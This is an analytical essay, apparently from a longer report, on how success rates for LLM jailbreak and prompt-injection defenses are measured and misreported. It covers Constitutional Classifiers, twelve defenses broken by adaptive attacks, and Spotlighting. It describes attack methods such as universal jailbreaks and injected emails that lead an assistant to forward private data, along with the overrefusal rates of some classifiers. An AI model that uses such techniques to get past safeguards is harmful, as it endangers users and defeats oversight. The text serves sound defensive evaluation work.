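| | Bounty program | Automatic test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Early, all four kinds of weapon | Later, chemical weapons only | Demo, chemical weapons only |
| Attacker | 183 active people | Prompts prepared in advance | 339 people |
| What counted as success | One jailbreak answers all ten questions in at least half the detail | One answer covers at least a quarter of the topics | Detailed answers to all eight questions |
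| Result | No successes | 4.4% of prompts, against 86% without classifiers | Four people passed, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Ordinary requests refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Not given |

In a bug bounty, a company pays people who report weaknesses. Anthropic told the participants how its system was built. For most of the program, it also let them resubmit after learning which answers had passed, so they could adapt. Based on usage logs, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), so the abstract's "over 3,000" is a cautious figure.

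Nobody got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak, but nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. The researchers excluded one apparent universal jailbreak because it relied on a fault in how they had deployed the filter. Excluding it was reasonable in a test of classifiers, though a real attacker would still have obtained the answers.

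The early version's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. This strictness made it useless as a product but also harder to attack.

For the automated test, the researchers trained new classifiers on a longer list of permitted subjects. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports results for 10,000 machine-generated prompts. Sharma and colleagues instead attribute the 95% to 5,681 "held-out" attacks, built with techniques left out of the classifiers' training. Some were entirely new and some were designed to get past classifiers, so this was a harder test than a list of old jailbreaks. But nobody adjusted the attacks to the finished system. The researchers also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset within set limits on false alarms. If those attacks overlapped with the ones in the test, the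 result somewhat overstates how well the classifiers work.

The 4.4% is the share of individual prompts that got a harmful answer, and no single technique got the model to answer all ten questions. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one harmful answer within 16 tries.

The public challenge ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and then four participants did. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. HackerOne, which ran the bounties, puts the total rewards at $55,000 in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four were 1.2% of participants, or about one for every 75,000 of the more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system.

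Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was harmful enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared. But participants had only a week, and Anthropic didn't offer prizes until the third day.

### Two versions in one abstract

In the abstract, Sharma and colleagues attribute the bounty result to an "early" version and the automatic result to "enhanced" classifiers. They list the enhanced version's drawbacks there, including 23.7% more computing, but report the early version's 44% figure only in the body of the paper. They conclude that defending against universal jailbreaks "while maintaining practical deployment viability is tractable".

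People had attacked a version that was too strict to sell, while the practical version had faced only prepared prompts. The 0.38-point figure also applied only to a filter for chemical weapons. With the improved method applied to all four kinds of weapon, the false refusal rate was about 1.74%. The TAR paper's first abstract also called its problem "tractable", but a later version removed the word.

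Anthropic states at the top of its post that the early version had "high overrefusal rates" and that the update was about as robust "on synthetic evaluations". Further down, it claims "a similar level of robustness" without limiting the claim to synthetic evaluations, and it never gives the 44% figure.

### What the headlines measured

VentureBeat's headline, that the method blocks 95% of jailbreaks, came from the automatic test. The story wrongly said Anthropic used the 10,000 test prompts to train the classifiers. If it had, the 95% would mean much less, because the classifiers would have seen the attacks before. The story also described the automatic test as a test of the prototype, and the bounty as a further test of the same system. A reader would mistakenly conclude that people had spent 3,000 hours attacking a system that almost never refused a harmless request.

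Kyle Orland's story for Ars Technica took its headline from the public challenge. Part of the story survives in Kowatek's repost, *Anthropic dares you to jailbreak its new AI model*. Orland distinguished the bounty from the automatic test but wrote that the best bounty result gave "usable information on just five" of the ten questions. Five is the number answered in full detail. Answers with half the detail could well be usable, and nine reports answered more than six questions by that standard.

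MIT Technology Review's headline included no test or figure. SecurityInfoWatch reprinted the story, by Will Douglas Heaven, under license as *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025). Heaven repeated the count of five without its condition, but was the only one of these reporters to interview someone who had taken part in the bounty. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the scale of the tests and said the system would "frequently refuse" basic questions about biology and chemistry. Heaven also quoted Sharma as saying "We're not saying the system is bulletproof" and that the goal was to raise the effort an attacker needs.

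The opening of the Financial Times story, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Makes 'Jailbreak' Advance To Stop AI Models Producing Harmful Results* (2025), contains no test results. It focuses on business, including Anthropic's fundraising and the hope that such defenses will persuade companies to adopt AI.

| Text | Test behind the headline or title | False refusals | Result of the public challenge |
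|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, abstract | Bounty | 0.38 points | Written before it |
| Anthropic, post | None | "High" for the early version; 0.38 points | Added |
| VentureBeat | Automatic test | 0.38 points | Missing |
| Ars Technica, reposted by Kowatek | Public challenge | 0.38 points | Missing from the repost |
| MIT Technology Review, reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch | None | "Frequently", in the early version | Missing from the reprint |
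| The Decoder (2025) | Public challenge, after an update | "Too many" in the early version; 0.38 points | First result only |

None of these outlets reported the 44% figure. As with the medical press releases, the omission started with the source, since the number wasn't in Anthropic's abstract or post. The reporters who described the $15,000 reward as a prize for a universal jailbreak were also following the post, so their readers had no reason to suspect that Anthropic had paid $95,000 for lesser jailbreaks.

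Smaller changes in wording also mattered. Anthropic had warned that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak". MediaPost's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier Challenges 'Jailbreaking'*, written for the advertising industry, changed this to "may not prevent every jailbreak". The new wording is true, but it omits the more serious admission that an attack might defeat the defense across a whole subject.

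When someone passed all eight levels, The Decoder changed its headline and put the news above the original article. The update relied on a February 9 post by Anthropic's Jan Leike, who wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic announced on February 13 that someone had, but The Decoder has not revised its update to include this. Reposts and reprints are even less likely to change when the original does. Anthropic's own post promoting the defense was the best place to learn that people had broken it, because the post has a dated log of changes and names the winners.

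### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned system and further attacks against the old one. The new output filter evaluates Claude's answer together with the user's request instead of on its own. To save compute, the system first checks Claude's activations with a lightweight detector, much as GAVEL does, and sends only suspicious conversations (about 5.5% of traffic) to a larger classifier.

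The researchers again paid people to attack the guarded model, this time to get answers to eight questions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
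|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| New filter alone | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the program | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

The top row affects how to interpret the 2025 bounty. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours against the early version. Attackers found four against a version that seldom refused ordinary requests, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. The early version's greater strictness probably explains part of the difference, though attackers had also had more time to learn.

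People spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic. These results support the 2025 abstract's conclusion much better than the 2025 tests did. The improvement in robustness over the previous generation is less certain. If the new system were no better, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

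In its post about the successor, Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in false refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the previous generation. Anthropic also repeats that the first classifiers "blocked 95% of attacks" that might otherwise get past Claude's training. That figure describes the fall in the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, not the share of all prompts refused. The post says the 2025 universal jailbreak was found in "a bug bounty program", which is easy to confuse with the earlier bounty, where nobody found one.

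The claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in the final version depends on the definition. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define universal jailbreaks as methods that consistently work on "a majority of target queries". The one high-risk vulnerability in the final version would arguably meet that definition, because it drew answers to at least six of the eight questions. The nine best reports from 2025 would also meet it if half the detail is enough. Readers can't check the attacks, and Anthropic requires participants in its continuing bounty program to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

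### Government testers and automated attacks

Testers outside the bounty programs had more success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found several universal jailbreaks in versions of the classifiers. They found weaknesses before and after deployment, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system in response. These testers had much more help than an ordinary attacker, including internal documents, unprotected models and the classifiers' scores. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge, in another footnote, that outside experts found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

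In February 2026, UK AISI announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack needed none of that inside information, which makes it more worrying for the threat model Anthropic cares about. It is unclear whether it also works on the successor's final version. More broadly, the institute found that safeguards had improved but that every system it tested remained vulnerable, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025).

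Unlike TAR, a defense on Anthropic's own servers can recover from such results, because the company can retrain the filters and every user gets the new version. The hours an attacker needs therefore give the company an idea of how quickly it has to respond, which makes them a useful measure here, closer to the minutes in a safe's rating.

### When a jailbreak is worth a headline

Reports that a defense failed also need to state their conditions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Within two weeks, Schneier on Security published *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) covered another dispute, in which a researcher claimed to have broken the model's safety controls and Anthropic replied that the demonstration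 had not bypassed its classifiers.

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had used the model to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. It also reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false refusals in routine programming. Like the 95% figure, this one covers attacks the company already knew about.

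Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, based on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the project as partly a search for a standard definition of "universal jailbreak". The draft, however, treats universality as a matter of degree, so a jailbreak that answered six of eight questions would get a score for breadth instead of being left out of the count.

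## Twelve defenses broken in one study, and how that was reported

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) that they had broken twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They gave attack success rates "above 90% for most" of the twelve and noted that the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

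Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the study, had helped break many of the image-classifier defenses, and they made much the same complaint about language-model defenses. They said designers were testing against old lists of attacks, or against general-purpose attacks that nobody had adapted to the defense. The researchers thought this testing was worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

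The study reported that defenses fail, so writers who left out a condition on that finding made the defenses look worse. The same kind of omission makes a defense look better when the reported finding is that it works.

### Four kinds of defense

| Kind | How it works | Defenses tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text that reminds the model of its task or its rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
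| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Uses a separate detector to check what enters or leaves the model | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten defenses prompt injections. For each defense, the researchers chose the kinds of attack they thought most likely to work. Most of the attacks came from software that repeatedly revised its attempts based on how the defended system responded. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

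MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents that comes with ready-made prompt injections. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, the method that the *Deep Ignorance* team compared with filtering, failed against 100% of adaptive jailbreaks on a standard collection of harmful requests. PIGuard performed best, stopping every ready-made injection when the researchers used it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.

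MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON raises an alarm, on the assumption that the instruction came from something the agent read. The title of the 2025 paper that introduced MELON calls it a "provable defense". With one open-weight model, an attack that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time and one that used full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping MELON secret would have prevented only about a fifth of the successful attacks.

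Data Sentinel's designers tested it against their own adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time. As with the thirteen image-classifier defenses from 2020, the original adaptive test was too weak.

Like those thirteen, the twelve are not a random sample, so they can't show how often defenses fail in general. But according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a research paper on detecting prompt injections, a different team had already bypassed all eight defenses it tested in 2025, with success rates above 50%.

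### What the percentages count

In the AgentDojo tests, the automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each of about 80 scenarios. A scenario counted as broken if any try worked, so the 71% for PIGuard is the share of scenarios broken. In the scenarios it broke, the attacker needed a median of 46 tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 1.5%. The conversion is rough because the attacker learned from its failures, but someone could report the same experiment as either 71% or something close to 1.5%.

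The results also depend on the model behind the defense. The first three columns of figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defense | Ready-made attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
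| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

Each of these defenses failed less than 90% of the time with GPT-5 Mini. This is largely due to the model, since the attacker broke only 75% of the scenarios when the model had no defense. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these failure rates too.

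A static test can also mean little if the attack fails even without a defense. The ready-made attack never worked on undefended GPT-5 Mini, so a company could put a useless filter in front of the model, run the same attack and truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%.

### A contest with more than 500 people

The researchers also held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges, writing text meant to mislead an agent that came across it during a task. Participants could watch what the agent did and adapt their next attempt, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. The researchers report that at least one participant succeeded in each challenge.

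That 100% is the combined result of many people. On 29 scenarios that both people and software attacked, the automated search succeeded in 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software. Comparing the software with the whole group is not quite fair to the software, because it had one run at each scenario while many people tried independently.

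An appendix reports the contest's success rates per submission, and some of these make a defense look quite good. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. It would be accurate to report either that MELON cut the success rate by 96% or that people broke it. If each attempt independently has a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 173 attempts, which is not many for a crowd. MELON also lowered the rate for four of the other five models. The exception was GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, where the rate rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

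For several defenses, attacks succeeded more often with the defense than without it. With PromptGuard, for example, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. This doesn't show that PromptGuard helps attackers, because the contest paid for the shortest successful attack. People had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of an attack that already worked, and each success would raise the rate.

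The software developer Simon Willison was among the first to write about the study. His *New prompt injection papers* (2025) quoted the abstract with "for most" intact but added that the human attackers had defeated "all defenses". The study's appendix has contest results for only five of the twelve defenses, and nobody in the contest attacked RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ or Data Sentinel.

### The limits the researchers stated

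Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test where they could, so they warn that the rates are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". Circuit Breakers' 100% and PIGuard's 71% come from different tasks and attackers, so they don't show that PIGuard is the better defense. For Data Sentinel, the paper's main figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, not an attack success rate. That accuracy was over 80%, about as good as that of a model without a defense.

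The researchers also assumed an attacker with ample computing power. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defense should not be called secure if a day on a cluster of processors is enough to defeat it. The effort still matters to a buyer. In the AgentDojo tests it was usually small, with a median of 13 to 110 tries per broken scenario, depending on the defense and the model. But the attacker was helped by seeing each detector's confidence that it had found an attack, which an outsider may not be able to see.

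The third caveat is the most relevant to buyers. Detectors are easy to install and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", and Nasr and colleagues call them a useful but limited part of a broader defense.

The researchers also left out a class of defenses, such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written. They skipped these because their attacks were "guaranteed to fail" in most of the chosen scenarios. They added that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Five of the fourteen authors had helped design CaMeL, so they had an interest in its reputation, but the reason they gave is technical and others can check it.

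This exclusion matters for anyone who reads that "every" defense fails, because the critics expected one kind of defense to hold in most of their scenarios. It may still fail against an attacker who studies it. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* set out an adaptive test for CaMeL and similar systems, and described the result of a strong attack on them as still unknown.

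### Few replies from the designers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses they broke. The 2025 paper mentions notifying the companies whose models the contest used, but doesn't mention contacting the designers of the twelve defenses. None of those designers seems to have published a direct reply.

However, some of the people behind the study had previously developed or written about defenses. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the paper's main authors, had co-written the paper that proposed StruQ. Sander Schulhoff, who helped run the contest, had written a guide to Prompt Sandwiching in 2024. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he now calls prompt-based defenses the "worst of the worst".

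Schulhoff also goes further than the paper on detectors, writing that they "don't work" and don't discourage attackers. Schulhoff's reason is that contestants kept trying until they got through. But they were competing for prize money, so their persistence is poor evidence about a casual attacker who might give up after the first refusal, and that is where Nasr and colleagues thought detectors could help. Schulhoff sells training courses and red teaming, and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but also writes that most companies have little to fear from these attacks. In February 2026, Schulhoff added a note admitting that the post had misdescribed CaMeL.

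Meta, which makes PromptGuard, published advice for developers three weeks after the preprint. The advice fits the preprint's findings, though it was not a reply to them. Meta recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of three abilities: processing untrusted material, reaching sensitive systems or data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. According to the passage Willison quoted, developers should follow this rule until research makes it possible to detect prompt injections reliably.

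### VentureBeat's version

VentureBeat covered the study in *Researchers broke every AI defense they tested*, an article for security managers. The headline is fair, since Nasr and colleagues concluded that none of the twelve defenses was robust. The article reports that attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against "most" of them, and its figures for defenses based on prompting and training match the paper.

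A paragraph later, the writer lists three of the four kinds of defense and adds, "All collapsed." That describes MetaSecAlign more accurately than PIGuard, which still protected 29% of scenarios after 800 attempts on each. The article doesn't mention PIGuard's result, the secret-knowledge defenses, CaMeL, or the researchers' view that detectors have some value.

The VentureBeat article moves from the twelve defenses to "Most AI security products", which it says are tested against unrealistic attackers. Nasr and colleagues made a similar complaint about published defenses in general but did not survey the market. Still, the twelve were not all academic prototypes. Model Armor is a Google product, and businesses can use the detectors from Meta and the security company Protect AI. A security manager could reasonably take those results as a warning about similar products, though not as a measurement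 of them.

More seriously, the article credits the study with experiments it didn't contain. Under a heading about web application firewalls, which screen traffic to websites, it reports that the researchers "threw known jailbreak techniques at these defenses" and names Crescendo and GCG. The paper and its appendices include no test of a web firewall or of Crescendo, and the researchers used GCG against one defense, RPO. The article also lists ArtPrompt among the techniques outside attackers use "exactly as the researchers did", but it isn't in the paper.

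The writer also credits the researchers with a "critical observation" that descriptions of defenses end up in AI training data, which does not appear in the preprint. These additions may be sensible points from the writer or the security executives quoted in the article, but a reader can't tell them apart from the findings.

Nasr and colleagues called one type of automated attack "particularly appealing" when the attacker can see only a model's output, but their paper doesn't rank attacks by how well they work in that setting. In his newsletter, Willison called the attack "particularly effective" and said it used 32 sessions of five rounds each. VentureBeat also used "particularly effective" and wrote that the attack needed "just" 32 sessions. The paper's figure is 32 sessions, or 160 exchanges, for every sample attacked. VentureBeat may have chosen the same words independently, but the match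 suggests that the newsletter was a source.

### How "for most" disappeared

Shorter retellings often dropped the two-word qualifier on the main figure. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Reveal 90%+ LLM Defense Failure* (2025), which cites a social media post, reports that attackers bypassed "every major defense" with over 90% success. Further down, the page gives success rates of 71–94% against filters and 80–89% against the secret-knowledge defenses. Its full headline also dates the test to 2024.

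*The Illusion of Invincibility* (2026), on the website Creati.ai, also applies the 90% to all twelve defenses and describes the study as "released this week", three months after the preprint. It then gives a table of results for five categories of defense, such as "Perplexity-Based Filtering", with a success rate above 94%. The paper has no such categories or results. Readers would probably trust the table more than the surrounding prose, because exact figures look copied from the source.

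Aigazine keeps the different rates for different defenses but reports that PIGuard "was breached in 71% of attempts". The number is correct but the unit is wrong, as with WIRED's "thousands of attempts" to retrain a model. Aigazine also understates one failure. It says Data Sentinel was "compromised over 80% of the time", but the researchers got past it in every case, and the 80% was the hijacked model's accuracy.

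*Why Every Defense Against Prompt Injection Gets Broken* (Elumalai, 2026), a tutorial on the developer site DZone, keeps the word "most" but describes the twelve defenses as "actual production-grade techniques teams are deploying right now". That fits Model Armor and perhaps several others, but most of the twelve come from research papers. The summary under the headline also calls all twelve prompt injection defenses, although two are for jailbreaks. The advice is closer to the evidence than the headline is. Elumalai recommends limiting what an agent can do, in the style of CaMeL, and then adding filters so that fewer attacks reach those limits.

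Researchers also leave out "most", as when *Beyond Pattern Matching* gives a success rate above 90% "against twelve published defenses". The paper also attributes the defenses' failures to the attacker's access to a model's gradients or to the boundary between what a detector allows and blocks. A reader could wrongly conclude from this that hiding a model's internal workings would prevent most of these attacks, when Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defense.

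Caveats disappear from bad news about defenses much as they do from good news. Underselling a defense is less dangerous than overselling it, because too little trust rarely leads to a break-in. But a company that believes every filter fails nine times out of ten may remove a cheap one that was stopping casual attackers, or may not consider defenses the study left out.

Some later work has reported the finding with its conditions. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites the twelve broken defenses without adding a rate, then tests defenses for web-browsing agents against two attackers. The first uses a fixed attack and knows nothing about the defense. The second, adaptive attacker knows how the defense works, though not its weights, and gets up to ten rounds of feedback.

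### Seven questions for a vendor

VentureBeat did something for buyers that none of the other retellings did as directly. It ended with seven questions to ask a company that sells AI defenses:

1. How often do adaptive attackers get through?
2. How does the product detect attacks spread over several turns of a conversation?
3. How does it handle encoded text?
4. Does it filter outputs as well as inputs?
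5. How does it keep track of a conversation?
6. How does the company test against attackers who understand the defense?
7. How quickly can the company respond to new attacks?

The article claims that each question "maps directly to a failure documented in the research". The first and sixth do, and the third has some basis because the automated search sometimes tried encodings. The study did not test attacks spread over a conversation, measure how fast companies update their products, or compare input filters with output filters. The questions on these topics may still be good, but they need evidence from elsewhere.

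The first question is the best advice in any of the coverage. VentureBeat says the rate should be measured with attackers "who know how the defense works and have time to iterate", and warns buyers not to accept a near-zero figure without such a test. A buyer should also ask how many tries the attackers had, and whether the rate is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of goals the attackers achieved.

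None of the seven questions is about false alarms or lost usefulness. PIGuard resisted the adaptive attacks better than any other detector in the study, but the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, down from 74%.

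## Spotlighting, and how robustness figures reach products and buyers

Spotlighting is one of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, and Microsoft offers it as an option in its cloud service for building AI applications. The success rate from the original paper therefore appeared in a product announcement, where a company deciding whether to turn Spotlighting on might read it.

### How Spotlighting marks a text

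Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed the method as protection against prompt injections hidden in documents, web pages and emails. All of them worked at Microsoft. Software first alters the untrusted text. The developer's instructions then explain the alteration to the model and tell it not to obey anything in text that looks like this. There are three versions:

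- Delimiting puts a special marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a marker throughout the text, for example in place of every space, so that "Lunch is at noon" becomes "Lunch^is^at^noon".
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read but which looks nothing like the developer's instructions.

An attacker who knows the marker could imitate it, so Hines and colleagues suggest choosing a new one at random for every request. If a marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N*ᵏ. With five characters from a set of 20, that is one in 3.2 million. But a random marker only keeps the attacker from forging the boundary, and the defense still depends on the model not following instructions inside the marked text.

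Hines and colleagues compare this to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as voices. Putting the tones at separate frequencies prevented accidents but didn't stop callers who deliberately imitated them to get free calls. Hines and colleagues write that Spotlighting is likewise "not perfectly secure against interference", and that they don't clearly understand why it helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested a version on Google's Gemini, offers a partial explanation. The researchers found that the marks mainly break up the wording of an attack, making the model less likely to react to it, so they expected the defense to work poorly against some kinds of attack.

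### Where "below 2%" comes from

In their abstract, Hines and colleagues call Spotlighting "a robust defense" and report that it cut the attack success rate "from greater than 50% to below 2%" in their experiments, with minimal impact on the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

Researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation on the same simple attack, which told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted the attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer, so a model that summarized the document and also mentioned the keyword counted as having resisted. That is a reasonable way to score this attack, and a looser measure showed the same trends. But a real attacker may not need to take over the whole answer, because an agent could write a perfect summary and also forward a private file.

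Without a defense, about 50% to 60% of the attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded. The table shows the results for the two stronger versions of Spotlighting on the same model.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded, summaries | Attacks that succeeded, questions and answers | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamarking | 3.1% | 8.0% | None found |
| Encoding | 0.0% | 1.8% | Very harmful |

On this model, neither version did everything the abstract claims. Encoding reduced the attack success rate to below 2%, while datamarking preserved the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models, such as GPT-4, which handled encoded text well on most tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so encoding's effect on ordinary tasks is probably less of a problem now.

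The more important gap is that the Spotlighting paper doesn't measure how the defense holds up against adaptive attacks. It tells developers to assume that the whole prompt has leaked, and it advises against delimiting because an attacker who had seen the prompt could easily get around it. It argues that careful design would make the other two versions hard to attack, but it doesn't test this.

Hines and colleagues were more skeptical of showing the model a few examples of attacks and how to handle them than of Spotlighting. The examples brought the attack success rate below 5%, but they distrusted the result because the examples and the test attacks came from the same limited knowledge of how attackers behave. A test built on one simple attack deserves some of the same distrust. They expected Spotlighting to generalize better because it addresses the underlying problem that models can't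 tell data from instructions.

### What adaptive attackers did to it

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on the AgentDojo tasks. The ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, in line with the original paper. Their automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Participants in the online contest produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. These counts don't show how often an attempt worked or which defense is better.

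The 95% figure may not apply to datamarking or to encoding, which Microsoft's product uses. Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as a method that uses "special delimiter tokens", which suggests that they tested delimiting, the version its designers advised against.

A contest that Microsoft helped organize gives better evidence on a stronger version of spotlighting, which combined random delimiters with datamarking. In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams sent almost 371,000 emails to a simulated email assistant (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). The organizers told participants which defense they faced and how it worked, but not the exact markers. In the most complex task, teams had to make the assistant find a financial figure in someone else's email and send it to an outside address. The table shows what share of the teams that tried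 eventually succeeded when the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini.

| Defense | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, Microsoft's text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker, which checks a model's activations | 44% |
| A language model acting as judge | 32% |
| All four together | 17% |

About half of the teams got past Spotlighting, a much better result for the defense than 95%, but still far from "below 2%". In the same phase, less than 1% of all emails succeeded across all tasks and defenses, a figure that marketing material could accurately quote.

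Combining the defenses helped, but less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each defense stopped teams independently of the others, the share of teams able to beat all four would be

0.60 × 0.53 × 0.44 × 0.32 ≈ 4%.

The actual share was about four times as high, even though a single email had to beat all four defenses at once. The most likely reason is that a team skilled enough to beat one defense is often skilled enough to beat another. Stronger teams may also have been more willing to try the combination. A buyer who multiplies the failure rates of several products will therefore expect too much protection.

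Microsoft's researchers strengthened the defenses and ran a second phase in the spring of 2025. This time nobody got past the full combination on GPT-4o mini. The result is encouraging, but fewer people took part, and the researchers changed so many things at once that they couldn't tell which had helped.

In the contest, Spotlighting stopped almost every attack on Phi-3, a smaller model, when the assistant had many emails to read. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect this happened only because the model couldn't process the marked text, and they treated GPT-4o mini as the more realistic test.

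### From the paper to the product page

Microsoft announced Spotlighting to developers on March 28, 2024, in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors (Zarfati, 2024). The post gives no success rate. It presents delimiters as "a natural starting point" that reduces successful attacks and says datamarking works better, but it leaves out the paper's advice not to use delimiting in practice.

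The same post introduced Prompt Shields, the classifier that teams later attacked in the contest. Dark Reading confused it with Spotlighting, reporting that Prompt Shields would help developers set delimiters and mark input text. Prompt Shields was built to detect attacks, while Spotlighting marks all untrusted text, whether or not it contains an attack. The mistake is understandable, and Microsoft later made Spotlighting part of Prompt Shields.

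Microsoft gave a different figure in a security blog post from about the same time, *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*. It reported that Spotlighting cut the success rate "from more than 20% to below the threshold of detection". The post doesn't identify the models or give the number of attacks. The threshold depends on the size of the test, so "below the threshold of detection" doesn't necessarily mean zero.

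That August, roeeoz (2024), a Microsoft employee writing for developers, was more cautious. *Architecting secure Gen AI applications* groups Spotlighting with other ways to write safer prompts and warns that these alone won't block "a sophisticated attacker". Such prompts do force the attacker to use more complicated methods, which are easier to detect and leave a clearer trail. Writing a good system prompt is only the first of nine items on the post's checklist.

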